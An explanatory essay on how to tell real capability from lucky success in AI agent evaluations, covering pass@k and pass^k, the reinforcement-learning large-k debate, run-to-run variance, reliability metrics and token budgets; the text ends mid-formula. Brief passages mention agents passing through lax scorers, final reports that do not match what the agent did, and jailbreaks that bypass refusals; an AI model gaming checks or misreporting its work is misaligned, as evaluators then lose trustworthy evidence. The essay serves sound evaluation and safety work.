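# Separating Competent Goal Pursuit from Lucky Success in Evaluations of AI Agents

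## What makes a success count as competence

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that gives it a goal, lets it run commands or browse the web, returns the results and prompts it for the next step until the work ends. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. Some of these tasks test abilities that could do serious damage if misused, such as breaking into computer systems. Neither a pass nor a failure proves whether an agent has the ability being tested. It can pass by guessing, or because the program that marks its work accepts incorrect work, and it can fail because time ran out one step before the end.

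### The parts of an agent evaluation

A small hacking exercise illustrates the parts of an evaluation. The *task* is an instruction, such as to find the secret string on a web server. The *environment* is where the agent works, here a practice copy of a server with a known flaw. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. A *run*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, with every message, action and tool result in order. The *budget* is the limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the run ends when the agent reaches it. The *scorer*, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run passed.

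Whether a success counts as competence depends partly on what the scorer checks. Anthropic's January 2026 definitions for agent evaluations separate the transcript of a run from its outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A scorer that reads only the message would pass the agent even if it booked nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, define two related conditions. Under "outcome validity", the scorer correctly indicates whether the agent solved the task. Under "task validity", an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. They report that flaws in popular benchmarks misstate performance by up to 40%. Task validity is the harder condition,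 and few real tasks meet it, because it requires that no agent can pass without the capability and that no agent with the capability fails.

A dangerous capability evaluation uses this approach to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's process in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The developer writes tasks that represent potential misuse, chooses a level of capability at which misuse could occur, and maps that level to a measurable score. Choosing the level is a separate problem. If the model scores below it, the developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm and needs no special protection. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" safety case, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. If the model scores above the level, the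 developer adds protections such as monitoring, restricted access and tighter security for the model's weights.

A lucky pass may lead a developer to guard a model that did not need guarding, whereas a misleading failure may lead one to release a dangerous model without protection. The inability argument relies almost entirely on failures. Shah and colleagues add that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the evaluators did, so a failure in the laboratory is weaker evidence than it looks.

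### The success probability

An agent given the same task ten times may pass four times. Language models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list, so runs diverge, sometimes from the first command. The quantity of interest is the *success probability*, p, which is the chance that a given agent passes a given task in one run under a stated protocol. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) defines the corresponding quantity for single questions as the fraction of sampled responses that are correct, in the limit of infinitely many samples. Nobody can run an agent infinitely many times, so every published success rate is an estimate of p.

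p belongs to a model in particular circumstances, not to the model alone, because doubling the budget or swapping the scorer can change p without changing any of the model's parameters. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its parameters and architecture alone. They treat the prompt, the scaffold and the sampling procedure, including the temperature setting that controls how random the choices are, as background conditions. They grant that this line is largely conventional and that a very complex scaffold may amount to a new model. On their usual way of drawing it, a bare model resembles the tennis player in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* entry, who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve now. Similarly,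 a model without tools cannot break into anything now, whatever it could do with them.

The environment also affects p. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 13 models on a reference environment and on variants of it, and in one variant all 13 lose tasks. The paper also gives a reason not to infer p from a benchmark average. In its hypothetical example, a model attempts each of ten tasks four times. In one case it solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none. In another it solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. The average can be 60% in both cases (24 passes in 40 attempts), but the first model has lost abilities, with p near 1 on six tasks and near 0 on four, while the second has become unreliable, with middling values of p on almost every task.

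### From a fluke to an ability

Even if evaluators knew p exactly, would a high p amount to competence? *Position* (2025) calls for a theory of capability behind AI evaluations, and argues that most evaluations treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means. Philosophers have studied a related question, what it is to be able to do something, for more than a century.

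Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that a person can do something without having the ability to do it. If ability were a kind of possibility, this could not happen in many systems of modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity), because in them whatever happens is possible. His counterexample, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and lacks the ability to repeat it. *Week 1*, a seminar handout on ability (Mandelkern, 2024), reproduces a longer passage with two more cases that should concern evaluators more. Kenny could not spell "seize", but he guessed and got it right half the time. Pope Pius XII gave gracious speeches in English that he had learned by heart, though he could not speak English in the normal sense. More throws would soon expose the darts player, but Kenny's spelling would stay at 50% over any number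 of trials, and the Pope could presumably have given the same speech every week. Repeated trials can therefore establish how often an agent succeeds without showing what ability, if any, that success rate measures.

Kenny allowed an exception for tasks hard enough to rule out lucky success, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls, where a single performance may suffice. Many agent tasks are somewhat like this. If the secret string on a server consists of sixteen random letters and digits, a blind guess has about one chance in 8 × 10^24 of being right, so a single correct answer all but rules out guessing. It does not rule out other explanations, such as the agent finding a copy of the string in a log file that anyone could open, or the scorer accepting any string of the right length.

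A better answer is what philosophers call the conditional analysis, on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard objections. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses still had the ability to make it, but the analysis implies that she didn't. The philosopher Keith Lehrer objects that the analysis also grants abilities people lack. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets would eat one if she chose to, but she is unable to touch them. One repair for the golfer case is Romy Jaster's account, which, in simplified form, grants an ability to anyone who succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

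Harding and Sharadin apply the conditional analysis to machine learning. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, reliably across many test questions, the model succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for that explanation, without making any claim about minds or wills.

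They also propose a behavioural test for it, which they illustrate with addition. A model that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 may be adding, or it may be following an instruction in the prompt to output 57 whatever the question, or to output a random number between 50 and 60. The tester therefore makes both relevant and irrelevant changes to the question. A model that adds should change its answer when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". The model told to output 57 fails the first check, and the random one will probably fail the second. In the full protocol, evaluators pose many questions under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that the test does not explain as attempts at X, and look at how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

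Because this account's definition requires only *some* set of background conditions, success with one good arrangement of prompt and tools can establish a capability, but failure with any number of poor ones does not establish inability. The account also sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern, so the threshold has to depend on the capability.

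Their test has limits, most of which they state. Behaviour never fully establishes which explanation is best, and for some capabilities every change to the question is relevant. The test is also harder to apply to agents because it requires identical output after an irrelevant change. That suits a two-digit sum, but a competent agent may use different commands every time it attacks the same server. For agents, the test has to compare what the runs achieve and how the steps within each run fit together.

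### Rate and route

The definition combines two questions that evaluators do better to ask separately. "Reliably" concerns how often the agent succeeds, while "directed at" concerns whether it succeeded by working towards the goal. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, draws a similar line for human abilities. Anyone can roll a number below six with a fair die five times in six, but doing so doesn't exercise an ability. A learner driver may park one car with full control and still be unable to park in most other circumstances. Kikkert's second dimension is the range of circumstances in which someone can perform an act, which is broader than a success rate under one fixed protocol, but with success rates too, neither control nor frequent success guarantees the other.

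| | Directed route | Undirected route |
|---|---|---|
| Passes often | The agent finds and uses the flaw in nine runs of ten | The scorer passes an agent that does nothing |
| Passes rarely | The agent finds a hard flaw by sound work in one run of ten | A guessed password happens to be right |

In the lower left cell, the agent fails nine runs out of ten. In each of those nine, it reads the server's code, follows a plausible but unproductive lead, and exhausts its budget. In the tenth, it notices that the login page relies on a cookie, a small file stored in the visitor's browser that the visitor can edit. It forges the administrator's cookie, checks that the server accepts it, and reads the secret string. Chance partly determined which lead the agent tried first, but everything after that was skilled work. Unlike the darts player, the agent can be expected to succeed again, about once in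 every ten runs if the estimate holds. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can run the agent many times, which is why evaluators also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent runs passes.

A careless scorer is enough to produce a case in the upper right cell. Suppose the task is to repair the flaw without taking the website down, but the scorer checks only that the site still loads. An agent that does nothing passes ten times out of ten. Its p is 1, and more runs would only confirm a number that doesn't measure skill.

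Blind search is hard to classify as either competence or luck. An agent that tries every password on a list is, in one sense, working towards the goal, and the method would succeed against a real server with a weak password. Its success counts as competence only if the evaluator's claim is about that kind of attack. If the evaluator meant to measure whether the agent can find flaws in code, a brute-force pass is lucky.

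An agent can pass a task without being competent at it. It may have guessed correctly, searched blindly until something worked, memorised the answer, or found it in the environment. It may also have had more attempts or hints than the claim about its competence assumes, or the scorer may have accepted work that fell short of the goal. A competent agent can also fail because the run was unlucky, the budget ran out too soon, the scaffold broke or lacked a tool, the prompt did not bring out everything the model can do, the scorer rejected a valid solution, or the model declined to try.

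### Capability and propensity

Declining to try is a matter of *propensity* rather than capability. A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is how often it does something when it is free not to. An agent that breaks into a server on instruction has shown that it can, but not that it would do so unasked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the distinction a mathematical form. More of a capability always improves performance, but too much or too little of a propensity can hurt, so the paper models the chance of success as high only while the propensity lies within the interval the task demands. Boldness would be an example in the hacking exercise. An agent with too little of it never sends the exploit, and one with too much crashes the server on the second command. Either agent can fail this way without lacking technical skill.

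Refusal is the case that matters most for dangerous capabilities, and it has the same structure as Lehrer's red sweets. Most people would say that the person in Lehrer's example is unable to eat the sweet. Similarly, a model that its developer trained to refuse hacking requests might succeed if it tried, but it does not try. For a safety evaluation, it is more useful to say that a model has the capability if it would succeed when it tried, because its aversion may not last. Harding and Sharadin point to "jailbreak" prompts, which get models to respond to requests they would normally refuse. Their protocol discards runs in which the model did not try, so a refusal counts neither for nor against the capability. This leaves the evaluator with less evidence. If an agent refuses in nine runs and fails in the tenth, the evaluator should report only one failed attempt.

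## Repeated independent attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent the same hacking task ten times, resetting the server and clearing the agent's memory before each run, and the agent passes three times. The simple estimate of p, the chance that a single run passes, is 30%, but most people who rely on the result need a different number. An attacker who can make five attempts wants to know the chance that at least one works, which is pass@5. For a company that depends on the agent every day, pass^5, the chance that all five work, is closer to what it needs.

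### The two measures and their estimators

If runs are independent, their probabilities multiply. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k and all pass with probability p^k. Hence:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

Both measures equal p when k is 1. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, pass@k rises towards 1 as k grows, while pass^k falls towards 0. On a benchmark, evaluators compute each measure for each task and then average over tasks. The formulas fail if one run affects another, for instance when the agent finds files left by an earlier run.

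All that evaluators have is a count of c passes in n runs, and a tempting shortcut is to put c/n in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, warned that this gives a biased estimate of pass@k. They took the measure from earlier work on code generation and supplied the estimator that later studies adopted. Imagine drawing k of the n recorded runs at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The remaining draws contain at least one pass, and their share is the estimate of pass@k. The measure pass^k came three years later, from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Its estimator counts the draws that contain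 only passes:

- estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both estimators are unbiased because any set of k runs picked from n independent runs is itself k independent runs. Each set therefore gives the right answer on average, and so does the mean over all sets. An evaluator could make only k runs and check for a pass, but Chen and colleagues note that this estimate can have high variance. They instead generated 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

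In the hacking example, n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The estimate of pass^5 is 0%, because only three runs passed. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%, for pass@5 and 0.3^5, or 0.24%, for pass^5.

The unbiased formula gives the correct pass@5 on average, even though its estimate here may look too high. If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 83.2%, which the shortcut matches exactly when the agent passes three runs in ten. But that happens only about 27% of the time. Averaged over every number of passes the agent might produce, the unbiased estimate is 83.2% and the shortcut is about 76%. The shortcut averages too low because one pass fewer lowers it more than one extra pass raises it: two passes give 67.2%, three give 83.2% and four give 92.2%. For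 pass^k the curve bends the other way, so the shortcut averages too high. An unbiased estimate can still be wrong for a single set of runs, so a pass^5 estimate of 0% from three passes in ten does not mean that the agent could never pass five times in a row.

A high pass@k is also less useful to someone who can't tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. For one version of Codex, 77.5% of problems had at least one passing solution among 100 samples. When they kept the sample with the highest average log-probability, 44.5% passed, compared with 37.7% for a single sample. Much of the gain from taking 100 samples therefore depended on using the tests to choose among them. An attacker can often tell which attempt worked, because a break-in either gets access or doesn't.

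### What an average hides

Agents with the same score can differ greatly, like the two models with equal averages in the previous section, and pass@k and pass^k measure the difference. For example, two agents might both pass 30% of their runs. Agent A always passes three tasks in ten and never passes the others, while Agent B passes each task with probability p = 0.3.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
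|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent B | 30% | 83.2% | 0.24% |

Extra attempts don't help agent A solve more tasks, but they let agent B solve most of the benchmark. These agents are the two extremes, so any agent with a 30% average must have a pass@5 between 30% and 83.2% and a pass^5 between 0.24% and 30%. Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to a published average assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, and nearly always overstates pass@k.

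Current models can also rank differently on pass@5 and pass^5. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports five runs per task on programming work in codebases unfamiliar to the models. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%, a small difference. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Which agent is better depends on whether the user can make several attempts and check them.

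An agent can become much more reliable with little change in pass@k. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests agents that diagnose the cause of system failures, with three runs per case. Moving from a weaker model, Luna, to a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once (pass@3) by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The improvement came mostly from consistently solving cases that the weaker model solved only some of the time.

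### Guessing with many attempts

Pass@k requires only one pass in k attempts, so anything that occasionally produces a pass raises it. Someone who guesses blindly among 100 answers is right 1% of the time. The chance of at least one correct answer is about 5% over five independent guesses, but it rises to 63% over 100 (1 − 0.99^100) and 99% over 500. The problem therefore arises when k is large and the answer space is small.

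In a clear case from *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts per problem, the model reached a pass@k of 100%. In principle any model would do so with enough attempts because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the usual way of sampling gives every possible output a nonzero probability. Kim and colleagues therefore count a problem as within a model's ability only if p exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. In practice they treat a problem as out of reach if none of 256 attempts succeeds, which gives 95% confidence that p is below about 0.012.

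Scoring errors accumulate under pass@k, just as lucky guesses do. If a scorer wrongly accepts one failed run in fifty, the chance of at least one false pass over 100 failed attempts is 87%. pass^k nearly eliminates occasional flukes, since a guess with a 1% chance of success succeeds five times in a row about once in ten billion tries. But it gives no protection against a fault that recurs on every run, such as the scorer in the previous section that always passes an agent that does nothing.

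### The dispute over large k in reasoning models

Researchers who train reasoning models (language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer) disagree about whether a high pass@k at large k shows real ability. The argument is about a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. The base model is the model before RLVR.

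Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already solve these problems, and that RLVR makes correct solutions more frequent but adds no new kinds of reasoning. They also concluded that RLVR narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

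To address the objection about guessing, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest solvable math problems, which a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. On the much harder AIME24 competition problems, the count was five out of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. The trained models did slightly worse, with 23 of 25 and four of six. On code, guessing almost never produces a program that passes a whole set of unit tests, and the base models overtook the trained ones there as well. Yue and colleagues add that k = 128 or 1,024 is a realistic number of attempts, far smaller than the number random typing would need to succeed.

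Kim and colleagues also propose a plausible mechanism. If a model writes, say, eight answers to a hard problem and all are wrong, that problem contributes nothing to the training update. Easier problems then determine the update, which can make correct answers to the hard problem even rarer. In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 83% of the problems that the base model had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts moved into the group with the highest success rate after training. Of the problems it had solved one to four times, 17% dropped to zero correct attempts.

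Yet the same experiments weaken the idea that RLVR only changes how often existing solutions appear. When Kim and colleagues trained the base model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it on correct answers from the RLVR-trained model, accuracy reached 74.2%. The RLVR-trained model's correct answers were evidently better training data than the base model's.

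Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) challenge the large-k argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that base models often reach the right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning, so their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. If D of G attempts meet that standard, the estimate is 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K), the same formula as pass@K with a stricter definition of a pass. When they compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@K, as it had for Yue and colleagues, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The gap was especially large on the 2025 set, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers can't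 account for it.

This is good evidence that some of the base model's late successes were lucky, but it has limits. Another language model judged the reasoning because there were too many chains of thought to read by hand. Wen and colleagues had it check each one several times, and they read some of its harder judgments themselves, but a judge that occasionally accepts bad reasoning has many chances to do so over 1,024 attempts. The effect was also less apparent on two easier benchmarks, Math-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

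Dragoi and colleagues kept the definition of a pass but required a minimum success rate. Their Cover@τ is the share of problems on which p is at least τ. Agent A has a Cover@τ of 30% at every threshold above zero, while agent B has 100% up to τ = 0.3 and 0% above it. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 every threshold counts equally. At k = 100 the weights centre on a threshold of about 1%, so pass@100 mostly reflects whether a model solves each problem at least once in a hundred tries. The same derivation gives pass^k a weight of kτ^(k−1), which is concentrated near τ = 1 for large k, so pass^k mostly reflects the opposite end of the Cover@τ curve.

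On five mathematical tasks that differed from the training problems, the base model reached a 20% success rate on 14.9% of problems and an 80% rate on 1.1%. The best RLVR-trained version reached those rates on 33.6% and 23.3% of problems. The base model had done very well on one of the tasks at large k, but its coverage fell sharply when Dragoi and colleagues counted only problems on which it reached a success rate of at least 2.5%.

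A threshold removes flukes only if it is higher than the success rate of guessing. On yes-or-no questions, guessing is right about half the time, so a 20% threshold doesn't remove it. A threshold can also remove real but rare solutions. The agent from the previous section, which finds a hard flaw by sound work in one run of ten, scores zero at τ = 0.2. Cover@τ is therefore a stricter measure of the success rate, whereas CoT-Pass@K tries to check the reasoning. To test whether an ability exists at all, checking the reasoning is the better way to deal with guessing, provided that the judge is reliable.

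Later work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) notes that guessing sets a floor under pass@k once k is around 1 divided by the chance of a correct guess, and uses checkers that avoid this problem. When the base model overtakes the trained one, the paper interprets this as a sign that training moves success from some problems to others, and does not treat the base model's score as a ceiling. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly predicts losses mainly on problems where correct attempts are rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that both camps could accept. Training counts as extending a model's ability only if the model can then solve problems that it could not solve before with the same large number of attempts.

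There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the capability boundary of agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both the number of attempts and the number of interactions allowed in each. On tasks that require combining several tool uses, reinforcement learning extended what the agent could solve, and the gain came from better reasoning over the material rather than better retrieval. As late as October 2026, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) still described a disagreement between Yue and colleagues and researchers who hold that longer training expands the boundary.

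Guessing can't explain all of the base models' advantage, because the advantage also appears on coding problems and the solutions checked by hand were mostly sound. But guessing probably explains part of the advantage on problems with short numerical answers. An evaluator who finds one success in a thousand attempts at a dangerous task therefore has to inspect that success before treating it as a real solution.

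### How far agents' results vary between runs

Few agent tasks have only thirty possible answers, so blind guessing matters less for agents than in the mathematics dispute, but the gap between pass@k and pass^k is still large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer on the OSWorld benchmark. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of 97 tasks in industrial data analysis.

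| Agent and benchmark | k | Single run | At least one of k | All k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-Bench-Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-Bench-Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 in the Agent S3 scaffold, OSWorld | 10 | – | about 78% | about 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| 13 agents, DMAIC-Bench | 3 | – | 23–37% | 10–29% |

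DeepSWE-preview lies well between the two imaginary agents. If it had the same p on every task, its 34.4% average would give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. If its result on each task never varied between runs, both would be 34.4%. The actual figures, 52.9% and 15.5%, mean that it reliably solves some tasks, consistently fails many, and solves many others only in some runs. Bjarnason and colleagues treat the two measures as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on performance. These bounds apply only to five attempts, since a sixth could raise the optimistic figure and reduce the pessimistic one.

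The same pattern appeared in 2024, when Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed about 61% of single runs on their retail tasks but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. If its probability of success, p, had been the same on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so even that agent handled some tasks dependably.

In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. A benchmark that recorded one run per task could not have distinguished those 12 from the 12 it passed only sometimes. Sediqin and colleagues also found that even five runs per task can give an unstable result. They repeated the exercise on 50 of the same tasks, with the same settings, and sorted each score into pass, partial or fail. Scores fell into more than one category for 25% of tasks in the original exercise and 46% (23 of 50) in the repeat.

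Besides stability, their study checks whether the benchmark's own grading program reproduces each recorded score, whether the answer can be traced to work the agent did, and whether the agent's final report matches what happened. Of 84 recorded passes by five agents on Agents' Last Exam, only 19 (22.6%) satisfied all four checks, compared with 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench. Most rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam failed on re-grading or lacked evidence of work. On Terminal-Bench the main cause was instability, with 68 of the 180 passes changing to a failure in at least one of the five runs.

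The checks are strict, and a rejected pass does not prove that the agent cheated. A few tasks had graders that Sediqin and colleagues could not rerun offline, and these count as failures. But the check for traceable work would miss a value that an agent invented and printed through a script.

On both benchmarks, the scores of unstable recorded passes fell on average when the agent ran again. This is expected, because selecting runs that passed selects for good luck as well as ability. The scores of recorded failures on Agents' Last Exam rose. The selection effect is stronger when an impressive demonstration is chosen from many runs.

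An agent that completes a task once may fail it on another attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that removing random sampling did not make agents fully reliable. Ambiguous instructions were another cause, since OSWorld tasks can have several reasonable readings, of which the scorer accepts only some. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria, using the scoring scripts as a guide while trying not to give away the solution. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5.

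They also counted tasks individually, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. With clearer instructions, more tasks became fully reliable than stopped being fully reliable. The difference was 48 tasks for GPT-5, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9 for Kimi 2.5, the last of which was too small to be statistically significant. Some of the apparent luck in the original results therefore came from whether the agent happened to choose the interpretation that the scorer accepted. Failures caused by choosing a different interpretation are weak evidence about whether the agent can operate a computer.

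Variation across attempts can also show that agents barely have an ability. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, 18 tasks require the agent to notice that a statistical check has failed and switch to a different analysis. Eleven of the 13 agents had no such task that they solved on all three attempts, and the best agent had two.

### Princeton's reliability metrics

Passing every time is only one part of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) defines twelve metrics in four groups, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. It applies them to 15 models on two benchmarks.

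| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, superficial changes to the environment, and rewording of the prompt |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
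| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its constraints, and how severe the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. It is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that passed. This value equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the outcomes, p̂(1 − p̂), to its maximum, 0.25. A task scores 0 if half its runs pass and 1 if every run has the same outcome. Agent A would score 1, and agent B, with p̂ = 0.3 on every task, would score 0.16.

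An agent that fails every run also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but it makes the score easy to misread. If an agent improves from passing 10% of runs on a task to passing 50%, its pass^k rises but its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Estimating the score from few runs also biases it upward. For a task with p = 0.5, five runs give an average score of 0.2 instead of the true 0, because five runs can never split evenly and sometimes agree by chance.

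The main finding is that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks and barely at all on open-ended ones. Every model had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. Some of the lag in outcome consistency may come from the formula, since agents that improve from always failing must pass through a middle range where their results are inconsistent. The formula can't explain the whole result, because the overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. The score excludes safety, where an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

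Princeton also reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests this may be because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. This seems to conflict with the root-cause study, in which the stronger model was far steadier. The measures may explain part of the difference. A small model that fails a task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, but does not raise the share of cases solved every time. The models and tasks also differed, so neither result supports a general rule that scale makes agents more or less reliable.

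The consistency metrics also measure how a run unfolds. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but take them in a different order. This variation is a defect for a bank that has to audit each step, but it is weak evidence of luck, since a skilled person who repairs the same fault twice may also vary the order.

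## Budgets, resubmission and feedback within a run

Suppose the agent in the hacking exercise needs 90 commands to find and exploit the flaw, but the evaluator has capped runs at 60. The agent reads the server's code, finds the flaw and starts to write its exploit, and then the scaffold ends the run. The scorer doesn't find the secret string and records a failure, as it would for an agent that had spent all 60 commands on the wrong approach. Repeating the run ten times wouldn't show that the agent can break into the server, because p really is close to 0 under this protocol.

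Evaluators cap runs because tokens cost money and a stuck agent may never stop by itself, but they often don't report the cap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit, and 28 did not state how many answers an agent could submit.

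A token cap affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would need. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Because the pattern holds for the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, wasteful agents can't be the whole explanation.

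A budget of 2.5 million tokens may therefore be ample for short tasks but too small for the longest ones. AISI's clearest example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, some of which may need more tokens than any agent had.

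### Capability curves

AISI recommends showing the effect of the cap with a *capability curve*, which plots success against the budget. McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from runs with one large cap. For each run, they record how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that passed within that budget. Suppose three of five runs pass, after 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens. The curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million.

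If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound, and a developer can't use it to argue that the model lacks the ability. McFadyen and colleagues test for this by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

- growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

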